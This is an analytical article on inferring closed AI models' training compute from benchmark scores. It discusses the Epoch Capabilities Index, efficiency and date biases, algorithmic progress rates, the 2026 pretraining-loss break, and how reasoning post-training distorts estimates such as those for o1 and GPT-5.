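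The same formula shows how precisely a test measures capability at different points on its curve. Near the middle of the curve, a difference of three percentage points corresponds to about 1.5 index points on WeirdML but only 0.6 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI gives a more precise estimate for a model whose capability is near 145. WeirdML is useful over a wider range, because scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI. Scores near either end of a curve give little information about capability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after these corrections.

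A merged scale has two advantages for estimating compute over fitting a separate compute curve for each benchmark. First, a separate curve needs several reference models with usable scores on that benchmark, whereas a merged scale can rate the reference models using older, easier tests and a recent closed model using harder ones. Second, saturated tests are less of a problem, because harder tests can still distinguish between models when the easier ones no longer do. However, Ho and colleagues think that their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. That would make a model tested mainly on new benchmarks look too capable, and so raise its compute estimate.

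### Is one number enough?

A single capability score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they mostly are. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The exact choice of benchmarks also seems to matter little for the overall score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a capability measure built from different benchmarks and reports that it has a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch AI's index across 118 model versions.

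Still, a single number leaves out more for recent models than Ruan and colleagues' figure of nearly 80% suggests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the index's data on newer benchmarks explained only about half of the variance. A second, weaker component distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, mainly Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their fit. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

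The analysis of "Claudiness" offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything at once, or many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them. The author takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation. That explanation would make compute harder to estimate, because a high index score could then reflect a large investment in specialised training data as well as a large training run.

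### Converting the index into compute

Epoch AI uses no information about compute when it fits the index. Anyone who wants a compute estimate has to add a second relationship, between capability and compute. Ho and colleagues use a straight line for this:

P = k ln C + v

This has the same form as the reference line that Ruan and colleagues fitted, except that it uses natural logarithms. Ho and colleagues use it to study algorithmic progress, but it also converts capability into compute. If two models have the same k and v, a capability gap of ΔP means their compute differs by a factor of e^(ΔP/k).

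For example, on their original scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-4o has 1.77. k averages 0.168 over three generations of Llama models, so GPT-4o's score corresponds to e^(0.17/0.168) = 2.8 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts GPT-4o at 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This result depends heavily on k, which ranges from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2. Using 0.12 gives 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and using 0.20 gives 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

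All three figures are above the 3.8 × 10^25 that Epoch AI obtained from separate benchmark curves. Part of the gap is probably due to the choice of reference models. This calculation estimates how much compute a model as inefficient as GPT-4 would need, whereas Epoch AI had removed the less efficient models from its curves.

### Equivalent compute and physical compute

A little algebra shows what the inversion recovers. Suppose that a closed model is e times as compute-efficient as the reference family, so that with compute C it reaches the capability of a reference model trained with e × C. Its capability is then

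P = w log10(e × C) + v

and putting this into the formula for equivalent compute gives

C̄ = e × C

The result equals physical compute C, the number of operations the developer performed, only if e = 1. If the closed model is twice as efficient as its references (e = 2) and its developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the method returns 4 × 10^25. If the developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the method returns 1.6 × 10^25 and wrongly places the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Scores from any number of benchmarks determine only the product of e and C, so finding either one requires outside information about the other.

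The error can be a different factor at different levels of compute, since a developer's recipe can also change how fast capability rises with compute. Suppose a closed family has k = 0.12 and the reference family has k = 0.20, the lowest and highest of the Llama values. A tenfold increase in the closed family's compute would then look like a fourfold increase, so an estimate could be correct for a developer's small model and too low for its large one.

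These differences in efficiency can be large. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 on the current index and Grok 4 scored 147.4. Kimi used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which it marks as speculative, is 5.0 × 10^26, or 86 times as much. The original GPT-4 used almost four times as much compute as Kimi but scored only 126.0, so an estimate based on the index alone would give it the least compute of the three.

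The index's 90% intervals don't account for this kind of error, because they cover uncertainty about capability, not about the compute used to produce it. Kimi's interval runs from 145.1 to 154.6 and Grok's from 144.4 to 154.3.

Equivalent compute can still be more useful than physical compute to someone who cares about what a model can do. The EU AI Act uses training compute as a sign of "high impact capabilities", and by that standard an efficient model that is as capable as a much larger one deserves the same attention, even if it took less physical compute to train. Equivalent compute also gives capability a familiar unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside quantity, but that this makes the index harder to interpret.

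The unit goes out of date, though. The largest Llama 2 model used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so expressing a current frontier model in Llama 2 compute means extrapolating far beyond any model Meta trained with that recipe. Working out how much electricity a training run consumed, how many chips it needed or whether it crossed a legal threshold also requires the number of operations performed. Equivalent compute does not give that number, however precisely the benchmarks measure capability.

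## How far do better methods distort the estimate?

If a closed model is e times as compute-efficient as its reference models, the curve fitted to those models gives an estimate e times the closed model's true training compute. On a logarithmic scale, this factor becomes an added term, so the error can be split into parts, some of which can be corrected.

With C for the closed model's true compute and Ĉ for the estimate,

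log10 Ĉ = log10 C + log10 e

The bias is therefore log10 e orders of magnitude, where e is the efficiency advantage, regardless of the benchmark's steepness or difficulty. A twofold advantage raises the estimate by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold advantage raises it by one.

DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 42% on GPQA Diamond with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The curve through Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B (b = 1.36, m = 26.05) converts that score into 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times the actual amount. All three models came out between April and July 2024, so their release dates explain little of the difference in efficiency. The curve underestimates the compute of less efficient models. GPT-4, about a year older than the Llama models, scored 33%, which the curve converts into 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate.

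When methods improve steadily, the bias grows with the age gap between the closed model and its references. If efficiency rises g-fold a year and the closed model is t years newer than its references, the estimate is too high by t × log10 g orders of magnitude. For a model 18 months newer, the estimate is about five times too high if efficiency triples each year and about 32 times too high if it rises tenfold.

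### Separating compute, date and developer

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to measure the parts of e separately. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression is

logit(s) = β0 + β log10 C + δ + ν + ε

where s is the chance-corrected MMLU-Pro score. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and ν depends on its developer. Whatever remains, ε, belongs to the individual model. Dividing any of these terms by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute, so a period effect δ multiplies effective compute by 10^(δ/β). For a curve that ignores all three, the bias formula becomes

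log10 e = (δ + ν + ε) / β

The fitted slope β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a model's score from 0.50 to about 0.69. The period effect implies that a developer in late 2022 or 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 or early 2025 to reach the same score.

Differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much performance out of its compute, Microsoft about 60 times, and Nvidia about 61 times. Models also varied around their own developer's average. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of this remaining variation was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the gap was 186 times and the shared progress was 11 times. Mertens and colleagues suggest this may be because some developers deliberately trained for mathematics.

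Compute alone explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, and 47% remained unexplained after accounting for compute, date and developer. This makes it hard to estimate a model's compute from its score, even with the right corrections. The 809 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because 770 of them are versions of 211 base models.

The study leaves out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on the compute those models use when answering. For 16 models, the researchers took parameter and token counts from lifearchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates, because they knew of no other source for large proprietary models. Their main findings held when they dropped these 16. That check is less reassuring for imputation, because the dropped models supply much of the evidence about how efficient the closed developers are.

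The compute data have other problems. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4.0 × 10^27, which is 62 times Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. It lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6 × 671 billion total parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, and counting only those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Overstating compute in this way makes a developer look less efficient than it is. Random errors in the compute figures also tend to flatten the fitted slope, which raises the estimates for high-scoring models.

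### What the corrections do to one estimate

Take a closed model with a chance-corrected MMLU-Pro score of 0.70, whose logit is 0.847. The fitted constant is −21.10, the effect for the latest period is 0.692 and the effect for OpenAI is 0.805. Solving the regression for compute, with ε set to zero, gives three very different answers:

| Terms included | log10 C | Imputed compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
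| Latest period and OpenAI | (0.847 + 21.10 − 0.692 − 0.805) / 0.789 = 25.92 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Latest period only | (0.847 + 21.10 − 0.692) / 0.789 = 26.94 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Neither | (0.847 + 21.10) / 0.789 = 27.82 | 7 × 10^27 |

The last figure is the compute a small developer would have needed in 2022 or 2023. It is 79 times the first figure and 13 times the figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists. Only the first row is plausible for an OpenAI model from late 2024.

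The OpenAI term is very imprecise, however, with a standard error of 0.692, almost as large as the estimate. The 95% interval is −0.55 to 2.16, so OpenAI could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to about 550 times as efficient. With the other coefficients fixed, that range puts the example model's compute between 1.6 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

This range probably exaggerates the problem. OpenAI's models used far more compute than the typical model, so either a steep slope or an efficient developer could account for their high scores in the regression. If the true slope is lower than 0.79, the OpenAI term must be higher, and the two errors partly cancel. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the regression to major developers' models alone, and to the half of those models with the most compute. Using the coefficients from these two fits, the estimates for the same example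 are 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP respectively, close to the original 8 × 10^25.

But all three fits use the same compute figures for OpenAI's models, so they can agree and still be wrong. If those figures are all too high by some factor, the estimate for any other OpenAI model will be too high by the same factor. The 62-fold disagreement over GPT-4.5 is unlikely to apply to every model, but any part of it that does would affect the estimate in full. The fits also diverge at higher scores. At 0.85, the original regression gives 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and the one for larger models gives 3.8 × 10^27.

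The period effect is less certain than the single figure of 7.5 suggests. In the full sample, all the progress occurs between the first period and the second (October 2023 to June 2024), with none in the third. In the fit to major developers, the total effect is only 2.2 times. Among their larger models it is 51 times, because a flatter slope means the same rise in score corresponds to more compute. A date correction should therefore be used only with the slope from the same fit, and combining it with another study's slope can produce meaningless estimates.

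### How fast do methods improve?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects other estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Including error bars, they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The table lists several central estimates and the bias each implies for a closed model one year newer than its references. The first is the 7.5-fold gain, converted to a yearly rate using the midpoints of the two periods.

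| Source | What it compares | Fall in compute per year | Bias after one year (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, adjusted for developer | about 3.4× | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models at each date | 6× | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most efficient models at each date | 9× | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All the evidence, including post-training | 10× | 1.0 |
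| "60× per year" analysis, median | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× | 1.2 |
| "60× per year" analysis, weighted average | Cheapest model at each capability level | 57× | 1.8 |

Ho and colleagues found how fast capability rises with compute within a model family, then measured how much higher the best models scored each year than their compute would predict. The gain was 0.297 capability units a year. With an average slope k of 0.168, this means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which family is used to calculate k. The factor is 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from no progress to a factor of 50 a year.

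The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), hosted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, the paper takes the models that reached the score with less compute than any before, and fits a line through their compute over time. Because this compares models at the same score, it doesn't need the slope of score against compute. One comparison that supports a high rate of progress is between two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the compute. The newer model reasons at length before answering, though, which accounts for some of its advantage.

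A critic replied that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, since almost any later model would look like a huge improvement on them. Excluding both lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 times a year and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections are stronger. Newer models may have trained specifically for the benchmarks, and some of the lines pass through very few models. One capability level implied progress of 30,000 times a year. The author treats the calculated rates as only part of the evidence and estimates the true rate at about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic agreed that three times a year is too low for this kind of progress.

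These studies measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement. The "60×" analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly other developers reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. That rate suits a small, recent model that matches a much larger, older one. It would usually over-correct the estimate for a frontier model, whose developer is reaching a new level of capability and has nobody to copy. Ho and colleagues' main figure is closer to the right rate for a frontier model, but they excluded models known to be distilled, and a closed model may have been distilled without outsiders knowing.

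In 2024, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed the Densing Law, which applies the same kind of inversion to model size. They fit a curve to a family of reference models and use it to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's scores. They call this number the "effective parameter size". Dividing it by the other model's actual parameter count gives that model's "density", which corresponds to e. The best density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase per year.

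That rate can't simply be used to correct a compute estimate, because developers have been training small models on more and more text. A model trained on ten times as much text as a reference model of the same size will usually score higher, so its density is higher. But it also used ten times as much compute, and may be no more compute-efficient. Like equivalent compute, effective parameter size describes a reference model with the same score rather than the model the developer built.

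*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that all rates of progress estimated from published models are biased if developers choose how much compute to use according to how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the regression attributes some of the gain from those methods to compute, and the estimated rate is too low. If they use their better methods to save compute instead, the estimated rate is too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true rate could be as much as nine times lower than one of its researchers' papers estimated. This bias matters a great deal for a date correction taken from one dataset and applied to another. It matters less for the curve itself, because a curve that mixes the effects of scale and methods can still predict compute well for a closed developer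 that combines them in the usual way.

### Progress that depends on scale or data

The bias formula treats e as one number, but some methods help large models more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, although that is far beyond the scale of any model in the experiments. If current methods behave similarly, a correction measured on small open models is too small for a large closed one.

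Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by letting the slope differ between periods. The slope was 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last. The increase of 0.16 had a standard error of 0.19, so they couldn't tell whether the curve had become steeper.

Better data also accounts for much of the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined published training recipes with public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The newer text contributed more than the newer recipes. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the gains may come from data. That makes a correction based on dates alone less convincing, because published methods spread quickly between companies, while a company may never share a private dataset. Data chosen to help with mathematics or coding also raises some scores more than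 others, so e can differ between benchmarks.

### Can a date term fix the problem?

Ho and colleagues' figures can be used to test the size of this distortion. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, released 2.4 years later, has 2.65. The compute estimate for GPT-5 starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. A date term subtracts the part of the capability difference that better methods would have produced without more compute, and the slope k converts the rest into extra compute. Each yearly gain in this table comes from the same fit as the slope beside it.

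| Slope taken from | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | GPT-5 without a date term (FLOP) | GPT-5 with a date term (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 7 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^25 |

The uncorrected estimates are absurdly high, with even the lowest at eight times the compute of Grok 4. The date term brings all three into a believable range and narrows the spread between them from a factor of 33 to a factor of four. But the yearly gain is uncertain. For Llama 2, its 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.47, and the two ends of that interval give estimates for GPT-5 that range from 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Knowing that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 hardly helps to choose a figure, because estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of 62.

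A date term also needs recent models whose compute is known. Suppose that every developer stopped disclosing compute, and that an analyst wanted to fit a period effect δ to the models released since. Each new model would supply a score and an unknown C:

logit(s) = β0 + β log10 C + δ

If we add x to δ and subtract x/β from log10 C for every new model, the predicted scores stay the same. No number of models is therefore enough to distinguish better methods from more compute. More benchmarks would not help either, because each would have its own δ.

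The analyst can instead extend the past rate of progress, which assumes that the rate has not changed. Another option is to estimate the date term from recent open models, some of which disclose enough to calculate their compute, and to assume that closed developers have improved at the same pace.

Epoch AI faced this problem with Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. The model came out later than the others whose compute Epoch AI had imputed, so its true compute was probably lower than the curves would indicate. Epoch AI therefore did not impute a figure and recorded only that the model likely exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It judged this likely because the model performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI had estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and because Google had ample computing resources.

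The decision to place Gemini 2.0 Pro above 10^25 FLOP was sound, but the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out about a year earlier. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, matching it would have taken only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The decision therefore rests mainly on what Google could afford and would probably have chosen to spend.

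### Recent references and developer terms

Using only recent reference models removes most of the bias from age without having to assume a rate of progress. Epoch AI's Llama 3 filter serves a similar purpose by dropping inefficient models. But the remaining sample is smaller and may not resemble the closed model. Recent models with known compute include very efficient ones such as Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4's capability with about 1/86 of the compute. A curve fitted to models like Kimi would greatly underestimate Grok 4's compute.

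Developer terms account for such differences in efficiency directly, by comparing a closed model with others from the same company. Meta has published enough to calculate a reliable term for its models, but those disclosures also make the term less necessary. A term for OpenAI or Anthropic has to come from estimates of earlier closed models. If those estimates came from benchmark scores, the reasoning is circular, because the term measures how far the earlier models were from the same curve that was used to estimate their compute.

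A fixed developer term also assumes that a company's advantage over its rivals stays the same. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a company's innovations over time end up in the model effects, and the 41-fold gap in those effects remains after adjusting for both date and developer. By their figures, GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's average, so a developer term fitted to OpenAI's other models would underestimate its compute. Still, if an analyst has a trustworthy compute figure for one of a developer's earlier models, the best of these options is probably to start from that model and correct for date, because this requires assumptions about one company over a short time instead of about a whole industry.

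### The break in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and reported results for OpenAI's own models. The results show how OpenAI's pretraining had changed, but they come from base models, before post-training, so they exclude much of what affects benchmark scores. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and recent models are below 0.8.

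A report by the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time for the 13 models in the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If compute and methods keep improving at a steady rate, scaling laws predict a gradual slowdown instead.

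The flat stretch suggests that curves that use older models may overestimate compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that the record shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Benchmark scores rose enormously over those years, mostly because of post-training and reasoning. A method that attributes higher scores to a larger training run would have shown huge growth in compute while OpenAI's base models barely improved. The estimates of more than 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5 are an example.

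The steep stretch is harder to interpret, because both more compute and better methods reduce loss. If better methods explain most of the drop, efficiency has recently risen faster than any of the yearly rates above, and a curve fitted to models from before 2026 will overstate the compute of newer ones even after a date correction. If OpenAI instead trained much larger models, such a curve needs no further correction.

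*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a reply to METR's report, argues that both better methods and more compute played a part. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity that had been waiting for a successful method. This is plausible, and it would make date terms inaccurate, because they assume steady progress. If methods improve threefold a year, a model released just before the change with two-year-old pretraining methods would get a correction nine times too large.

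The Epoch Capabilities Index and a second capability measure stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from it, according to METR's follow-up note, which is summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long output, which perplexity doesn't measure. Whatever the cause, the relationship between pretraining and benchmark scores was different in 2026 than before. If the drop in loss came mainly from larger training runs, an estimate based on the index would have missed the increase in compute, which would have reduced or even reversed the usual bias towards overestimating it.

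The loss data cover only one company, OpenAI, and one kind of text, its own code. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. thezvi also reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Anthropic has since released a loss curve too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies, but differences in training data and tokens make their figures hard to compare. Neither curve can supply the missing date term unless the developer also publishes the compute behind each point.

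## What do post-training and distillation do to the estimate?

OpenAI's loss figures describe base models, but the models that outsiders test have also gone through post-training, which can raise a score a lot with very little compute. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, also raises the score because the model benefits from compute used to train the other one. A curve fitted to models without these advantages will usually overestimate the training compute of a closed model that has them.

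### How post-training raises scores

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of these reasoning models, that September.

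In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. A benchmark measures only the knowledge a model can use, so two models with identical pretraining can get very different scores.

A model's score depends on the compute used for pretraining, post-training and answering the questions. Until reasoning models arrived, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Answering takes far less than either. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes 20,000 tokens for each of 200 questions, it performs about 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 20,000 × 200 = 5.6 × 10^17 operations. Training Llama 3-70B took about 14 million times as many. Compute used for answering isn't part of training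 compute, but it can raise a score as much as several times more pretraining compute would.

### Post-training gains as compute multipliers

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured these gains using a curve that relates benchmark scores to pretraining compute. For OpenAI's models, the researchers fitted the curve to the GPT series, used it to convert a reasoning model's score into pretraining compute, and divided that by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. The result, which they call the compute-equivalent gain, is the post-training part of the efficiency factor e.

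o1's score on GPQA Diamond corresponded to about 9 times the training compute of GPT-4o, its probable predecessor. The researchers also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across both companies' models, the estimated compute multipliers ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. But the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

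Epoch AI imputes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to GPT-4o. If o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training that added 20% to its compute, o1 used 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reading o1's GPQA score off the curve gives 9 × 3.8 × 10^25 = 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at least seven times too high. An analyst who knows the base model would get a better estimate by starting with that model's compute and adding a little for post-training.

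Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", which allowed Epoch AI to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain is roughly a threefold gain from each, multiplied together. Testing such a model with thinking off would remove only about half the bias, measured in orders of magnitude. The two effects aren't fully separated, because even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

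The gains also differ between benchmarks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a multiplier four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, and raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. It helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suggests that developers can train more easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A median across benchmarks will therefore be more inflated if most of them test mathematics and code.

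Several assumptions make the multipliers uncertain. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when used without extended thinking, as an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but nobody outside the company knows whether reasoning training was the only change. Fitting the curve for the GPT series also requires compute figures for closed models, and Epoch AI's database has only benchmark-based estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If the fit used those estimates, the o1 multiplier is partly circular. Epoch AI adds that ignoring progress in pretraining methods may have understated the gain from reasoning.

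The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check based on more benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o scored 129.8 and o1 scored 142.3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 with thinking on. We can convert these gaps into compute multipliers using the number of index points that a tenfold increase in compute added within a model family, which was 19.2 between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models and 7.1 between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models. The multiplier is then 4.5 to 56 for o1 and 2.5 to 11 for Claude, with the Llama 2 rate giving the lower figures. These ranges are consistent with a central estimate of 10, but they are too wide to support a precise correction.

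### Why Epoch AI does not impute reasoning models

Epoch AI gives no benchmark-based estimate for o1, o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because these models use extra compute when answering. It says only that each probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, because each was probably built on a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and OpenAI and Google had enough hardware to train at that scale.

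Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting a training cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". That range is ninefold, whereas dividing a score-based estimate by an unknown multiplier between 1 and 100 would give a hundredfold range.

A curve for reasoning models would have to account for all three amounts of compute. A simple version is

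logit(s) = β0 + β1 log10 C_pre + β2 log10 C_post + β3 log10 T

where C_pre is pretraining compute, C_post is post-training compute and T is the average number of tokens per answer. Fitting it requires a good number of reasoning models with known values of all three. The values must also vary separately, because if bigger models always got more post-training too, the fit could not tell the two effects apart.

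Outsiders can measure T, and Epoch AI already counts output tokens in its own tests. They usually can't find out C_post, so a closed model's score gives only a set of possible combinations of C_pre and C_post. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which means β2 is at least as large as β1. An analyst who guesses C_post ten times too low would therefore get a C_pre at least ten times too high.

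There is almost no data for such a curve. Epoch AI had too few models from Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok to fit even a simple scaling curve for any of those families. Llama had no clear reasoning model, and there were no compute estimates for Gemini.

Sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups would not solve the problem either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that developers increased the compute used for answering, expanded reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. These changes are correlated but distinct, so models within each group would still differ widely in how much of each they had. The same analysis found no acceleration on an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML, possibly because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Such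 benchmarks may distort compute estimates less.

The amount of compute behind post-training gains has also changed. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts with a hundredth of the pretraining compute would catch up in eight months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, suggests that it had almost caught up for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. The o1 multiplier needs adjustment before it is applied to such models, because their total training compute accounts for much more of their improvement.

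Chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's post, so a curve of loss against compute would not need to account for T. But measuring each model's perplexity on the same text requires the base model's predictions, and outsiders usually have access only to the finished product.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.2 on the capabilities index, and GPT-5, released that August, scored 150.0. At the Llama 2 rate, this gap implies that GPT-5 used about five times as much compute, and at the Llama 3.1 rate more than 60 times as much. Allowing for five months of progress at tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, reduces these factors to about 1.7 and 23. Yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

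Epoch AI explains the reversal with a hypothetical example in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. Epoch AI calls the size of the saving a rough estimate because the data were limited and the effect depends on the benchmark.

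The saving doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or post-train a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says that scaling up post-training takes experiments, suitable training problems and time, which are all harder to get for a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

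The comparison covers only each model's final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

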